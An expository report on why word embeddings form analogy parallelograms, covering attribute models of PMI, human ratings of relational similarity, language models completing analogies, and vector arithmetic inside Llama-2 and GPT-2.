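Two attributes, royal and male, are enough for the famous analogy. *King* is (+1, +1), *queen* is (+1, −1), *man* is (−1, +1) and *woman* is (−1, −1). Suppose the four words are equally common. Sharing the royal value multiplies co-occurrence by 1.6, and differing on it multiplies co-occurrence by 0.4. For the male value, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. *King* and *queen* are both royal but differ in gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The logarithms of all the ratios give this PMI table:

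| Context word | king | queen | man | woman | king − queen | man − woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.652 | 0.247 | −0.734 | −1.139 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| queen | 0.247 | 0.652 | −1.139 | −0.734 | −0.405 | −0.405 |
| man | −0.734 | −1.139 | 0.652 | 0.247 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| woman | −1.139 | −0.734 | 0.247 | 0.652 | −0.405 | −0.405 |

The last two columns are identical. Changing a word from female to male has the same effect on its PMI values whether or not the word is royal.

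To get from the table to vectors, write r for a word's royal value and m for its male value. All sixteen entries then fit one formula:

PMI(x, y) = −0.244 + 0.693 r_x r_y + 0.203 m_x m_y

The coefficient 0.693 is half the logarithm of 1.6/0.4, and 0.203 is half the logarithm of 1.2/0.8. The constant is the same for every pair, so it has no effect on offsets. The rest is what we get by multiplying two vectors of the form (√0.693 r, √0.203 m), or about (0.83 r, 0.45 m). *King* is then (0.83, 0.45), *man* is (−0.83, 0.45) and *woman* is (−0.83, −0.45), so

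king − man + woman = (0.83, −0.45) = queen

The embedding is affine in the attributes, meaning that each attribute either adds a fixed vector to a common starting point or subtracts it. Korchinski and colleagues prove that, in their model, the parallelogram is exact for any number of attributes, however strong or weak each one is.

The model also explains why longer vectors work better, up to a point. A vector with one number can record only the strongest attribute, which here is royalty, so *king* and *queen* would get the same vector. A second number separates them. Once every attribute has its own direction, adding more numbers doesn't help.

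### Why PMI works better than raw ratios

The same example shows why the logarithm matters. Without it, the table contains the ratios themselves:

| Context word | king | queen | man | woman | king − queen | man − woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| queen | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| man | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
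| woman | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 | −0.16 | −0.64 |

Now the last two columns differ. With *king* as the context word, the difference between a male and a female word is 1.6 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.64 if both words are royal, but 0.4 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.16 if neither is. Because the factors multiply, the size of the gender step depends on royalty.

The raw ratios also contain a pattern that PMI doesn't have, which groups *king* with *woman* and *queen* with *man*. It comes from multiplying the two attributes together, and including it in the vectors breaks the parallelogram. With eight attributes, there are 28 such products of two, plus products of three or more. The product of two strong attributes can have more influence than a single weak attribute, so an embedding of limited size may include the product and leave out the attribute.

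In simulations with eight binary attributes and one word for each of the 256 combinations, PMI embeddings solved every analogy once they had at least eight dimensions. Embeddings of the raw ratios did worse, and their accuracy fell as dimensions were added when the attributes differed widely in strength.

Korchinski and colleagues then built embeddings from co-occurrences in Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and tested them on the older benchmark. PMI did better than the raw ratios, and its accuracy levelled off as the vectors gained dimensions, as the model predicts. As written, their scoring formula is the stricter test because it picks the nearest word from the whole vocabulary, including the input words.

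No language has a word for every combination of attributes, so the researchers tested whether the result holds when many words are missing. They simulated twelve binary attributes, which give 4,096 possible words, then kept only 15% of the words and added random noise. Accuracy was still excellent once the vectors had at least twelve dimensions. Noise was a problem mainly in very long vectors, which have enough extra dimensions to fit it.

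### Deleting the pairs being tested

Embeddings can learn the relation between *king* and *queen* without sentences that contain both words. Korchinski and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos in which the king and queen analogy still worked after the removal of every sentence that contained both words of a male and female pair, such as *king* and *queen* or *actor* and *actress*.

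The attribute model explains how this is possible. With twelve attributes, *king* has 4,096 PMI values, and deleting its co-occurrences with *queen* changes only one of them. Thousands of others still reflect that *king* is male. The patterns that represent the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, N, while the effect of the deletion grows no faster than √N. With 10,000 words, √N is only 100, so the deletion has a comparatively small effect.

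Korchinski and colleagues repeated the experiment on their Wikipedia data by removing the co-occurrences of the tested pairs from the table. Accuracy fell very little, except with very long vectors, where the deletions eventually broke the analogies.

This result is hard to explain if csPMI causes the parallelogram. After the deletion, *king* and *queen* never co-occur, so their csPMI is undefined, but the parallelogram remains. Fournier and Dunbar found that most of the word pairs needed for a paraphrase never occur together. The attribute model is also consistent with this finding, because in that model the evidence about each word is spread across the whole vocabulary.

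### Where real vectors differ from the model

The parallelograms in the model are exact, but those in real embeddings are only rough, even for inflections. Noise could explain some of the gap, but the assumption of independent attributes must also be wrong in places. Korchinski and colleagues themselves mention words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that form a hierarchy. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example "*open* is to *closed* as *high* is to *low*". The analogy makes sense to a person, but the words have so many other uses that their statistics are unlikely to match.

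Whether regular directions appear also depends on the embedding, the test data and the linguistic feature, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

Gender may not be a simple switch between +1 and −1 either. *ICA Lens* (2026) used independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent directions in data, to break a language model's word vectors into parts. *King* and *queen* shared a component that the researchers labeled "Royal", and each also had a strong component for its first letter. Components for women were prominent in *queen* and *actress*, but *king* and *actor* had other directions among their strongest components. In these words, being female looks like an addition to the vector and being male more like the default. In one version of Korchinski and colleagues' model, an attribute can also be neutral, and the main directions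 remain. But no royal or gender attribute in their model would explain the first-letter components.

### Circles and trees

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues extended the theory from binary attributes to continuous ones, such as the time of year. How often two months appear together in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, with December and January counting as neighbors. They proved that this regularity puts the months on a circle, and found the circle both in word embeddings and inside large language models.

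On a circle, the parallelogram rule can fail even when the relation is perfectly regular. Suppose the twelve months are equally spaced around a circle, and the test question is "January is to February as July is to what?" July is on the opposite side of the circle from January, so the step from July to August points in the opposite direction to the step from January to February. Adding February − January to July gives a point nearest to June instead of August. An analogy test would mark this answer wrong even though the vectors have the months in the correct order.

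Karkada and colleagues also recovered the circle of months, in the right order, after removing every co-occurrence between two months from a table of 25,000 words. They could do this because words such as *ski* appear more often near *December* than near *August*, and words such as *beach* do the opposite. A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not.

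*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry, with the circle as one special case.

The relation between a thing and its category produces another shape. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied this relation with WordNet, a database that links each word to more general ones, such as *owl* to *bird* and *bird* to *animal*. They found that words separated by fewer links co-occur more often. From this they proved that the main directions in an embedding should divide the tree of categories from the top down. In their example, one direction separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They confirmed the pattern in word2vec embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a Google language model, uses to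 choose its next word.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson noticed in 1973 that a single offset for "is a kind of" would give every animal the same vector. A series of splits avoids this problem because *bird* and *fish* can be on the same side of one split and on opposite sides of another. An embedding can therefore score badly on pairs such as *plum* and *fruit* but still contain information about categories.

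Nava and Wyart took their categories from WordNet, which people built. For their main tests, they also chose words with only one meaning in their word list and used trees in which every branch divides in two. Their results show that a human classification is clearly reflected in text and that embeddings capture it. A search for groups without WordNet might find others that are just as strong.

### Do the parallelograms reveal human attributes?

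A parallelogram is evidence that the statistics of the text separate along certain attributes. For example, switching from a male word to a female one changes the neighbouring words in much the same way for royalty as for everyone else. Some of these attributes will be human ones, since people wrote the text, but the theory doesn't show that a model must divide words up as people do. Korchinski and colleagues took the idea of attributes from psychology and showed that parallelograms follow from it, but a parallelogram doesn't imply a particular set of attributes. The basic model also gives every word a definite value on every attribute, so it can't represent borderline cases or better and worse examples of a category.

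The king and queen example shows why the reverse step fails. Replace royal and male with two new attributes, u = (r + m)/2 and v = (r − m)/2. In the order (u, v), *king* is now (1, 0), *woman* is (−1, 0), *queen* is (0, 1) and *man* is (0, −1). The analogy still works:

king − man + woman = (1 − 0 − 1, 0 + 1 + 0) = (0, 1) = queen

*Woman* and *king* are at opposite ends of the attribute u, with *queen* and *man* in the middle. English has no word for this attribute, but it fits the parallelogram as well as royalty does.

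Other evidence can favour the familiar description. If royalty affects co-occurrence more than gender does, as in the worked example, the vectors vary most along the royalty direction. But when two attributes affect co-occurrence equally, any mixture of them fits the statistics just as well. Nava and Wyart found this problem in their category trees, where the split between birds and fish could be mixed with the split between flowers and trees.

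Parallelograms can form in embeddings of things other than words. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) proves that they are unavoidable in the most compact vectors that store two yes-or-no features of four items exactly, though it leaves co-occurrence as the explanation for those in trained word embeddings. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) attributes them to vectors that are sums of parts, each recording what fills a particular position. One of its experiments used models trained on sequences of numbers, where the only attributes involved were which number stood in which place. Subtracting the vector for 3 1 0 from the one for 2 1 7 and adding the one for 3 5 0 gives roughly the vector for 2 5 7. The nearest sequence was the right one 99.2% of the time.

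## Do people make and judge analogies as the vectors predict?

The standard test sets compare vectors with an answer key that researchers wrote. But whether a model's concepts match human ones also depends on how people complete analogies and which analogies they find good. Rumelhart and Abrahamson collected such evidence in 1973, but only for thirty mammals. Later researchers covered many more relations, and their results differed depending on whether people judged analogies or produced them.

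### Rating how alike two relations are

In 2017, Chen and colleagues showed people two word pairs at a time and asked them to rate how similar the relations within the pairs were, from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar). The instructions gave kitten:cat and chick:chicken as an example of similar relations, and chick:chicken and hen:rooster as an example of different ones.

The word pairs came from SemEval-2012 Task 2, a public data set with examples of 79 relations in ten general types. Chen and colleagues took one relation from each type, picked 30 of its word pairs at random, and compared those 30 pairs with one another, which gave 4,350 comparisons in total. They added 1,850 comparisons between pairs with different relations so that people would use the whole rating scale. Each comparison got at least ten ratings. The average rating was 5.01 for pairs with the same relation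 and 2.70 for pairs whose relations were of different general types.

If the parallelogram rule describes these judgments, people should give higher ratings when the offsets of the two pairs are closer to parallel. This test is cleaner than the usual one because it doesn't involve searching for the nearest word, so the result doesn't depend on whether the input words are allowed as answers.

The prediction worked best for people and their tools, such as farmer:tractor and soldier:gun. It failed completely for synonyms (car:auto), opposites (old:young), and things paired with a quality they lack (fire:cold). A second measure, based on the distance between the two offsets, used their lengths as well as their directions. It predicted opposites and missing qualities better, and did very well on places and the things found in them, such as library:book.

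In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths returned to these ratings and checked whether people agreed less with one another about the relations that the vectors got wrong. Lower agreement didn't explain the differences.

A single offset can't represent the relation "is the opposite of". If *old* is the opposite of *young*, then *young* is the opposite of *old*, but swapping the two words changes the sign of the offset. The offset would therefore have to equal its own negative, which only zero does, and a zero offset would give every word the same vector as its opposite. The argument also applies to synonyms, but for them an offset close to zero is about right. Chen and colleagues suggest that a short offset represents similarity in meaning better than any particular direction does.

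### One pair of words, several relations

Chen and colleagues also looked for judgments that no choice of vectors could reproduce. In one comparison, participants saw either angry:smile or exhausted:run, thought about how the two words were related, then saw the other pair and rated how similar the relations were. The average rating was 4.76 when angry:smile came first and 2.36 when exhausted:run did.

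The researchers offer a plausible explanation. Someone who sees angry:smile first may think that an angry person doesn't want to smile, and an exhausted person doesn't want to run either. Someone who sees exhausted:run first may think that running makes a person exhausted, but smiling doesn't make a person angry.

This is a problem for a vector account because the angle and the distance between two offsets are the same whichever offset comes first. The account therefore predicts the same rating in both orders.

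The effect can also involve categories. People rated narrative:epilogue and animal:pig as more similar when animal:pig came first (3.84) than when it came second (2.80). A pig is a kind of animal, and an epilogue might count as a kind of narrative. But people who see narrative:epilogue first may think of an epilogue as something that comes after a narrative, and that relation doesn't fit animal:pig.

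Chen and colleagues chose 500 comparisons at random and got about 50 ratings for each one in each order. The 2020 paper lists 75 comparisons in which the order made a statistically significant difference (the 2017 paper reported 77). Chance alone would produce about 25, which leaves about 50, or roughly one comparison in ten, in which order had a detectable effect. The angry:smile example has the largest difference, and most of the other differences are about one point.

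A second constraint on distances is the triangle inequality. It states that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

If two relations are both close to a third, they can't be very far from each other. To test this, the researchers made up twelve sets of three word pairs, including nurse:patient, mother:baby and frog:tadpole. A nurse looks after a patient as a mother looks after a baby. A mother and baby are also an adult and its young, as are a frog and tadpole. But nurse:patient and frog:tadpole share neither relation.

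Peterson and colleagues turned the ratings into distances. They rescaled each rating to a similarity s between 0 and 1, then used the psychologist Roger Shepard's rule that similarity falls exponentially with distance, which gives d = −ln s. The table applies their method to this example.

| Comparison | Mean rating | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse:patient and mother:baby | 5.55 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
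| mother:baby and frog:tadpole | 6.35 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| nurse:patient and frog:tadpole | 2.45 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

The route through mother:baby has a length of 0.28 + 0.11 = 0.39, so the direct distance should be no more than that, but it is 1.42. Peterson and colleagues found statistically clear violations in nine of the twelve sets. The word2vec and GloVe offsets showed no such pattern.

The researchers designed these sets to violate the triangle inequality, so the result doesn't show how often people's judgments do so. The result also depends on how ratings are converted to distances. For example, adding 1.1 to all three distances in the table would make the direct route 2.52 and the longer route 2.59, which satisfies the inequality. No adjustment of this kind can remove an asymmetry, though, because the same two word pairs would still need two different distances.

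Both effects probably have the same cause. The pair mother:baby has at least two relations, and people use whichever one the other pair brings to mind. The offset between two fixed vectors, however, is the same in every comparison.

### Do these judgments rule out vectors?

Peterson and colleagues think vectors that stay the same in every context can't overcome the limitation. They leave open whether vectors that change with context could do better.

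Another defence of vectors had appeared before word2vec. Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, argued that behaviour comes from a mental process acting on stored knowledge, so the knowledge could be spatial even if the behaviour isn't. Their evidence came from word association, in which people say the first word that a cue brings to mind. People are much more likely to answer *baby* to *stork* than *stork* to *baby*. In one of the sets of vectors that Jones and colleagues built, *baby* was the 22nd closest word to *stork*, but *stork* was only the 9,279th closest to *baby*. The cosine is the same in both directions, but *stork* has far more competition. A simple choice rule takes account of this:

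p(target | cue) = cos(cue, target) / Σᵢ cos(cue, wordᵢ)

The numerator is the same in both directions, but the denominator, which sums the cosines for the words closest to the cue, is different. Jones and colleagues tested the rule on 38,740 strongly asymmetric word pairs. It predicted the direction of the asymmetry much better than chance for two kinds of vectors, but not for a third.

The newer embeddings did not do as well. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, used a similar rule to convert word2vec and GloVe vectors into probabilities, which need not be symmetric. Human associations include many chains like *asteroid*, *belt* and *buckle*, in which each word is strongly associated with the next but the first and last are hardly associated. The probabilities from the vectors did not reproduce this pattern, but those from a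 topic model did. A topic model describes a word by how likely it is to occur under various topics, rather than as a point in space.

The defence based on competition is also harder to apply to analogies, because participants in the angry:smile and mother:baby experiments rated a single comparison rather than choosing a word from thousands of competitors. Vectors that depend on context look more promising there, since the vectors for *mother* and *baby* could differ according to whether the other pair was nurse:patient or frog:tadpole. Rodriguez and Merlo (2020), in *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*, found that such vectors violate the triangle inequality, as people do. Their similarities were also asymmetric, but the asymmetries did not match the human ones. This study, too, concerned word association rather than analogy.

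The human judgments therefore count against one particular account, the one behind the standard analogy test. In that account, each word has one fixed vector, each pair of words has one offset, and the similarity of two relations depends only on the geometry.

### Predicting the answers people give

Peterson and colleagues asked 486 people to complete analogies rather than rate them, and collected about 30 answers to each of 858 questions. The questions included "wrench is to toolbox as goldfish is to what?" and covered relations such as parts and wholes, causes and effects, and categories and their members. People often disagreed. In each of the three sets of questions, the most popular answer got, on average, between 47% and 55% of the responses.

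The researchers then ranked the whole vocabulary of an embedding, more than two million words, by how well each word completed the analogy under a given rule. A better rule should rank people's answers nearer the top. They compared the parallelogram rule with two simpler rules that depend only on how close words are to each other.

Under C:D similarity, the best answer to A:B::C:? is the word closest to C. Linzen's program that ignored A and B used the same rule, but here the rule is used to predict people's answers.

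The nearest-neighbour rule comes from a 1993 study by Sadler and Shoben. For "A is to B as C is to what?", it predicts a word close to C if A is closer to B than to C, and a word close to B otherwise. In the toy example from the start of this report, *man* has a cosine of 0.89 with *woman* and 0.86 with *king*, so it is closer to *woman*. The rule therefore predicts a word near *king* both for "man is to woman as king is to what?", where *king* is C, and for "man is to king as woman is to what?", where *king* is B.

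In a parallelogram where A is closer to B than to C, the fourth corner is closer to C than to B. The nearest-neighbour rule reflects this property but not the direction of the offset.

C:D similarity predicted people's answers slightly better than the parallelogram rule did. Among answers that the two rules ranked differently, C:D similarity gave the better rank to 53.92% with word2vec vectors and 56.76% with GloVe. The nearest-neighbour rule did no better than the parallelogram rule with word2vec. With GloVe, it did better than the parallelogram rule but worse than C:D similarity. For people's most popular answers, the parallelogram rule did about as well as C:D similarity.

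These small margins are awkward for the parallelogram because C:D similarity doesn't use the relation, so someone could predict most answers about as well without reading the first half of the question. Peterson and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect the task. Rushed or confused people may settle for a word that goes with C because that is easier than working out a relation.

### Six language models answer the same questions

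If people often fail to produce good analogies because of haste and confusion, the parallelogram rule might still describe good ones. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, tested this idea by giving language models 846 stems, which are analogies with the last word missing. They reused the human answers from 2020. Six models answered every stem 40 times, ten times for each of four wordings of the question. Two of the models came from OpenAI, and the other four had publicly available weights.

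To compare the answers, Liu and colleagues averaged the GloVe vectors of all the answers to a stem, giving common answers more weight. They did this separately for people and for each model, then took the cosine between the human average and each model's average. They also compared random halves of the human answers, which had an average similarity of .898. Every model's answers were less similar to the human answers than that.

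In the United States, 390 adults rated 4,048 completed analogies from the SemEval stems. They answered the same question about similar relations, on the same seven-point scale, as in the 2017 study. The last column shows the average rating of a model's answers minus the average rating of people's answers.

| Model | Similarity to human answers | Rating advantage over people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | .825 | 0.18 |
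| o4-mini | .824 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | .817 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | .798 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | .797 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-27B | .781 | 0.08 |

All the advantages except Qwen3-32B's were statistically significant, but they were small for a seven-point scale. Some individual answers had larger advantages. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", the models' answer *shock* was rated 6.38, while the best human answer, *chaos*, was rated 5.62. Of the 1,869 rated answers that only models gave, 217 were rated higher than the best human answer to the same stem.

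People and models gave very similar answers for opposites, and for categories and their members, such as flower:tulip. A language model can evidently complete analogies about categories much as people do, even though the offset method does badly on them in static embeddings. Answers differed most for things and their states (beggar:poverty), times and the objects that go with them (infancy:cradle), and representations (portrait:person). Different answers weren't necessarily worse. For "infancy is to cradle as childhood is to what?", people tended to say *bed* and models *playground* or *swing*, and raters liked these about equally.

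The models did better than people because they answered more consistently. On average, the most frequent answer made up 85% of a model's responses to a stem and 64% of people's. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, no model was significantly better than people. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B were slightly worse, by 0.10 and 0.08 points.

This weakens the claim that people are poor at producing analogies. As a group, they find an answer as good as the models', but some individuals give weaker ones. The comparison also makes the models look more consistent, because sampling one model forty times is more like asking one person forty times than asking forty people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the settings for the four open models also excluded their least likely words.

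### Judging an analogy and producing one

Liu and colleagues then asked why some answers got better ratings. For each answer D, they used GloVe vectors to measure how parallel the offset from C to D was to the offset from A to B, which they call parallelogram alignment. They also recorded how close D was to C and how common the word D was.

A model's answers tended to have a larger rating advantage on stems where they were better aligned than people's. The advantage was slightly smaller when the model's answers were closer to C than people's were. Rarer words also got higher ratings, and this effect was about as strong as that of alignment. For "diary is to person as crown is to what?", for example, *monarch* got a higher rating than *king*. But alignment still predicted the advantage after controlling for word frequency, and it also did so among the most frequent answers.

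The models might give well-aligned answers because their own vectors form parallelograms. To test this, Liu and colleagues measured alignment in the words' hidden states at every fourth layer of the four open models. They then compared how well each kind of alignment predicted human ratings, using a standardized coefficient, β. A β of 0.2 means that a one standard deviation increase in alignment goes with a 0.2 standard deviation increase in the rating.

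GloVe, an older and much simpler set of vectors, predicted people's ratings better than the hidden states of models that had produced many of the answers. β was .193 for GloVe, compared with .094 for Gemma-3-27B, .041 for Qwen3-32B, .040 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and .033 for Qwen3-235B. These hidden states came from words presented alone. Hidden states from words presented inside the analogy predicted the ratings even less well.

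The parallelogram rule may therefore describe what people find a good analogy without describing how people or models arrive at one. Someone might answer *queen* to "man is to woman as king is to what?" because the phrase "king and queen" is familiar. That answer would still complete the parallelogram and appeal to a rater. Liu and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. Their hidden-state test shows only that simple offsets between word vectors predict the ratings poorly, so the models may still use geometry in some other way.

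Even as a description of good analogies, the rule explains less than 4% of the variance in ratings, which had a correlation of 0.19 with GloVe alignment. Some of the remaining variance is noise, since each analogy had only eight to ten raters. The raters were also asked to compare relations, which favoured alignment over closeness to C.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram's earlier failures may reflect the limits of human performance rather than a fault in the rule. But in their own data, C:D similarity still predicted the full range of answers better than the parallelogram did, for the models as well as for people. Language models aren't rushed or tired, so the explanation offered for people in 2020 can't fully account for this result.

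They reply that the average rank of an answer gives too much weight to complete misses. A rule that puts an answer 50,000th on the list has failed about as badly as one that puts it 5,000th, but the first miss adds ten times as much to the average. For the parallelogram rule, 1% of human answers accounted for half of the average rank. Near the top of the list, the parallelogram rule captured more answers than C:D similarity did, within the first 33 words for people's answers and the first 80 for the models'.

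That explains why the gap in average rank is so large, but not why there is a gap. Extreme misses don't distort the share of answers ranked in the top 0.1% of the list (about 2,200 words), and C:D similarity still did better on that measure. It placed 84% of people's answers there, against 78% for the parallelogram, and 89% of the models' answers, against 86%. Extreme misses also don't affect the 2020 comparison, which counted how often each rule ranked an answer higher than the other did. The parallelogram's lead at the top of the list concerns a minority of answers, since it placed only 22.4% of people's answers among its first ten words.

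Liu and colleagues also adjusted the GloVe vectors to form better parallelograms. They trained a single transformation of all the vectors on 123,454 analogies, after removing word pairs that appeared in the test data. The parallelogram rule's first choice then matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%, and 13.0% of the models' answers, up from 6.3%. For the models, the rule now stayed ahead of C:D similarity for the first 70,900 words, but for people its lead ended at word 93.

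Liu and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that people's judgments follow relational geometry in general rather than some peculiarity of GloVe. The improvement is real, but the training analogies were built from examples of 81 relations in a human classification, so training also added information to the vectors about which relations people recognize. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, suggested many of the word pairs, which may partly explain why the gain was larger for other language models' answers.

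C:D similarity may do well because a good answer usually has the right relation to C and is also close to it in meaning, as Liu and colleagues note of *queen* and *king*. When the relation between A and B is unclear, a person or a model can reasonably fall back on a word close to C. On this view, both rules describe part of the process.

### Author or subject?

People and models sometimes complete an analogy with different relations. Liu and colleagues give the example "diary is to person as biography is to what?" People answered *author*, because a person writes a diary, and raters preferred that answer. The models produced *subject*, which is also valid because a diary is about a person. SemEval lists diary:person with portrait:person under representation, which suggests that its compilers had this second relation in mind.

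For "backdrop is to vista as documentary is to what?", the models' answer was *reality*, which is what a documentary represents. People answered *story* or *film*, which are closer to what a documentary is. This time raters preferred the models' answer, rating it 5.6, against 5.0 for *story* and 3.8 for *film*. Across all the representation analogies, neither the models' answers nor people's had a significant advantage.

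Liu and colleagues suspect that raters favour whichever relation comes to mind most easily. For example, raters preferred *country* as the answer to "elizabeth is to queen as ireland is to what?", although *republic* is arguably more precise. If the suspicion is right, some of the same habits influence both the ratings and people's own answers, and the ratings may underestimate the models.

An answer key that accepts only *author* or only *subject* would count a difference in interpretation as a mistake. Someone who answers *author* still knows that a biography has a subject, so the answer is poor evidence about their concept of a biography. The same is true of a model's answer. The parallelogram rule can't distinguish the two interpretations either, because the offset from *diary* to *person* is the same vector whether the person writes the diary or is described in it.

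## Do large language models contain and use the same arithmetic?

A large language model computes a new vector for a word each time it appears, whereas a static embedding gives the word one fixed vector. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a starting vector for each one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each vector separately. The model adds these outputs to the token's existing vector to produce the token's hidden state at that layer. The word *bank* can therefore have one hidden state after "river" and another after "savings", and both change from layer to layer.

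A hidden state also has to contain more than a word's meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) illustrates this with the word *boat*. A boat is a vehicle that floats, but *boat* is also a lowercase English word and a singular noun that begins with *b* and rhymes with *coat*. Any of these facts could help the model predict the next token. The parallelogram rule compares whole vectors, so differences in spelling and grammar can hide a regular difference in meaning.

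Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, and the third records only spelling. *Greece* is (0, 0, 0), *Athens* is (0, 2, 3), *China* is (3, 0, 1) and *Beijing* is (3, 2, 0). Then

Athens − Greece + China = (3, 2, 4)

This point is 4 away from *Beijing* but only about 3.2 from *Athens*, so the answer is wrong. If we multiply every vector by a matrix that sets the third number to zero, the sum becomes (3, 2, 0), which is exactly *Beijing*.

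### Filtering hidden states for meaning

Feucht and colleagues built a matrix to do this for Llama-2-7b, a model that Meta released in 2023. In earlier work, they had identified two kinds of attention heads that copy from earlier text. Token induction heads copy the exact token, while concept induction heads copy roughly what a word means. Each head reads from a hidden state with a value matrix, V, and writes with an output matrix, O, so the product OV determines what it copies. The researchers added up these products for the top 80 concept heads:

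L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

They call this matrix the concept lens, and they made a token lens from the token heads in the same way.

To test the lenses, they put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" for countries and capitals, and took the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer. They multiplied each hidden state by L, calculated L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China, and checked whether the nearest word was *Beijing*. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 47% with the raw hidden states and 80% with the concept lens. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model did when prompted with five examples.

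These scores are not comparable with those for static embeddings, because Feucht and colleagues looked for the answer only among the words in the same task, whereas the usual test searches the whole vocabulary. The older benchmark's currency task, for instance, has thirty countries, so there are at most sixty candidates. The short list removes many likely wrong answers. But Feucht and colleagues did not exclude the input words, so the list still contains the wrong answer that static embeddings most often return, the third word of the question. When the arithmetic failed on the grammar tasks, the nearest word was often one of the three inputs.

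The concept lens worked better on tasks about meaning, while the token lens worked better on many tasks that change a word's spelling, such as turning *quick* into *quickly*. Both lenses worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked for verb forms such as *search* and *searches*. Feucht and colleagues suggest that adding *-s* to a verb has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens did better than a matrix summed from all the model's attention heads.

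Every matrix failed on some tasks. One was matching national parks with their states, such as Sequoia National Park with California. Feucht and colleagues think this relation may be too complex for the model to encode directly. The matrices also performed badly on opposites, as expected from the algebra of any single offset.

### Did the lens find human concepts or select them?

Feucht and colleagues did not design the concept lens to solve analogies. They had already identified the heads by what they copy, took the number of heads, 80, from the same earlier work, and built the matrix from weights the model had learned in training. A matrix summed over all the heads also did worse on most tasks. An arbitrary large matrix therefore probably would not have produced the improvement.

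The lens also can't create a parallelogram out of nothing. Because L is a matrix, L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China equals L·(Athens − Greece + China). The lens shrinks some differences between the sum and the right answer and preserves others. Feucht and colleagues found that a lens simplified from 4,096 dimensions to 256 worked just as well. Irrelevant information in the unneeded dimensions may also help explain why offsets between whole hidden states predicted people's ratings worse than GloVe did in Liu and colleagues' study.

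Still, the researchers made choices that favour familiar concepts. They called the heads "concept" heads because the heads copy what looks to a person like meaning, and they tested the lens on relations people had already named and listed. They also picked the introductory phrase for each task. Without a phrase, the lens did much worse on currencies, perhaps because a word like *real* is hard to recognize as money on its own. A lens that also grouped words in ways nobody has named could get the same scores.

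Even if the lens isolates the right 256 dimensions, it doesn't show how the model divides them. In the earlier king and queen example, a mixture of royalty and gender fitted the parallelogram as well as the two familiar attributes did. This remains true after any filtering that preserves the parallelogram.

### Adding a vector inside the model

Feucht and colleagues did the subtraction and addition outside the model. Llama-2-7b's hidden states could form parallelograms even if the model finds the capital of China in some other way. To learn whether a model uses the arithmetic, researchers have to change a vector while the model is running and see whether its answer changes as predicted.

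Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in GPT-2 Medium, a small and now very old OpenAI model, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. The model's final step turns a hidden state into a choice of token. They first applied that step to the hidden states in earlier layers to see how the prediction changed from layer to layer. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, the top token was *Poland* up to layer 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19. The feedforward network in layer 19 caused this change by adding a vector to the hidden state.

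If that vector means something like "go from a country to its capital", it should also work for other countries. Merullo and colleagues tested it on nonsense text that repeated three random words followed by *China*, so that the model would normally predict *China* next. They then replaced the outputs of the last few feedforward networks with the vector from the Polish example. The model's top prediction changed to *Beijing*, although the text contained no request for a capital.

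Across all countries, the correct capital became the top prediction only 21.3% of the time. A vector that capitalizes a word's first letter worked 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense worked 7.8% of the time. These figures understate how consistent the effect was, because the correct capital typically rose from about tenth place to third. But the capital vector made no real difference for about 37% of countries, and for Armenia it produced *Vienna*. In GPT-J, a larger model from 2021, capitalization worked well again, but the effects on capitals and the past tense were weaker.

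Merullo and colleagues also removed feedforward networks from several models. Removing 24 of these networks from BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, reduced accuracy by 17% on questions about an object's colour when the model could copy the answer from the prompt. When it had to capitalize the answer instead, accuracy fell by 73%, to almost zero. This suggests that the feedforward networks matter when the answer isn't already in the text, but it doesn't show that they always work by adding a fixed vector.

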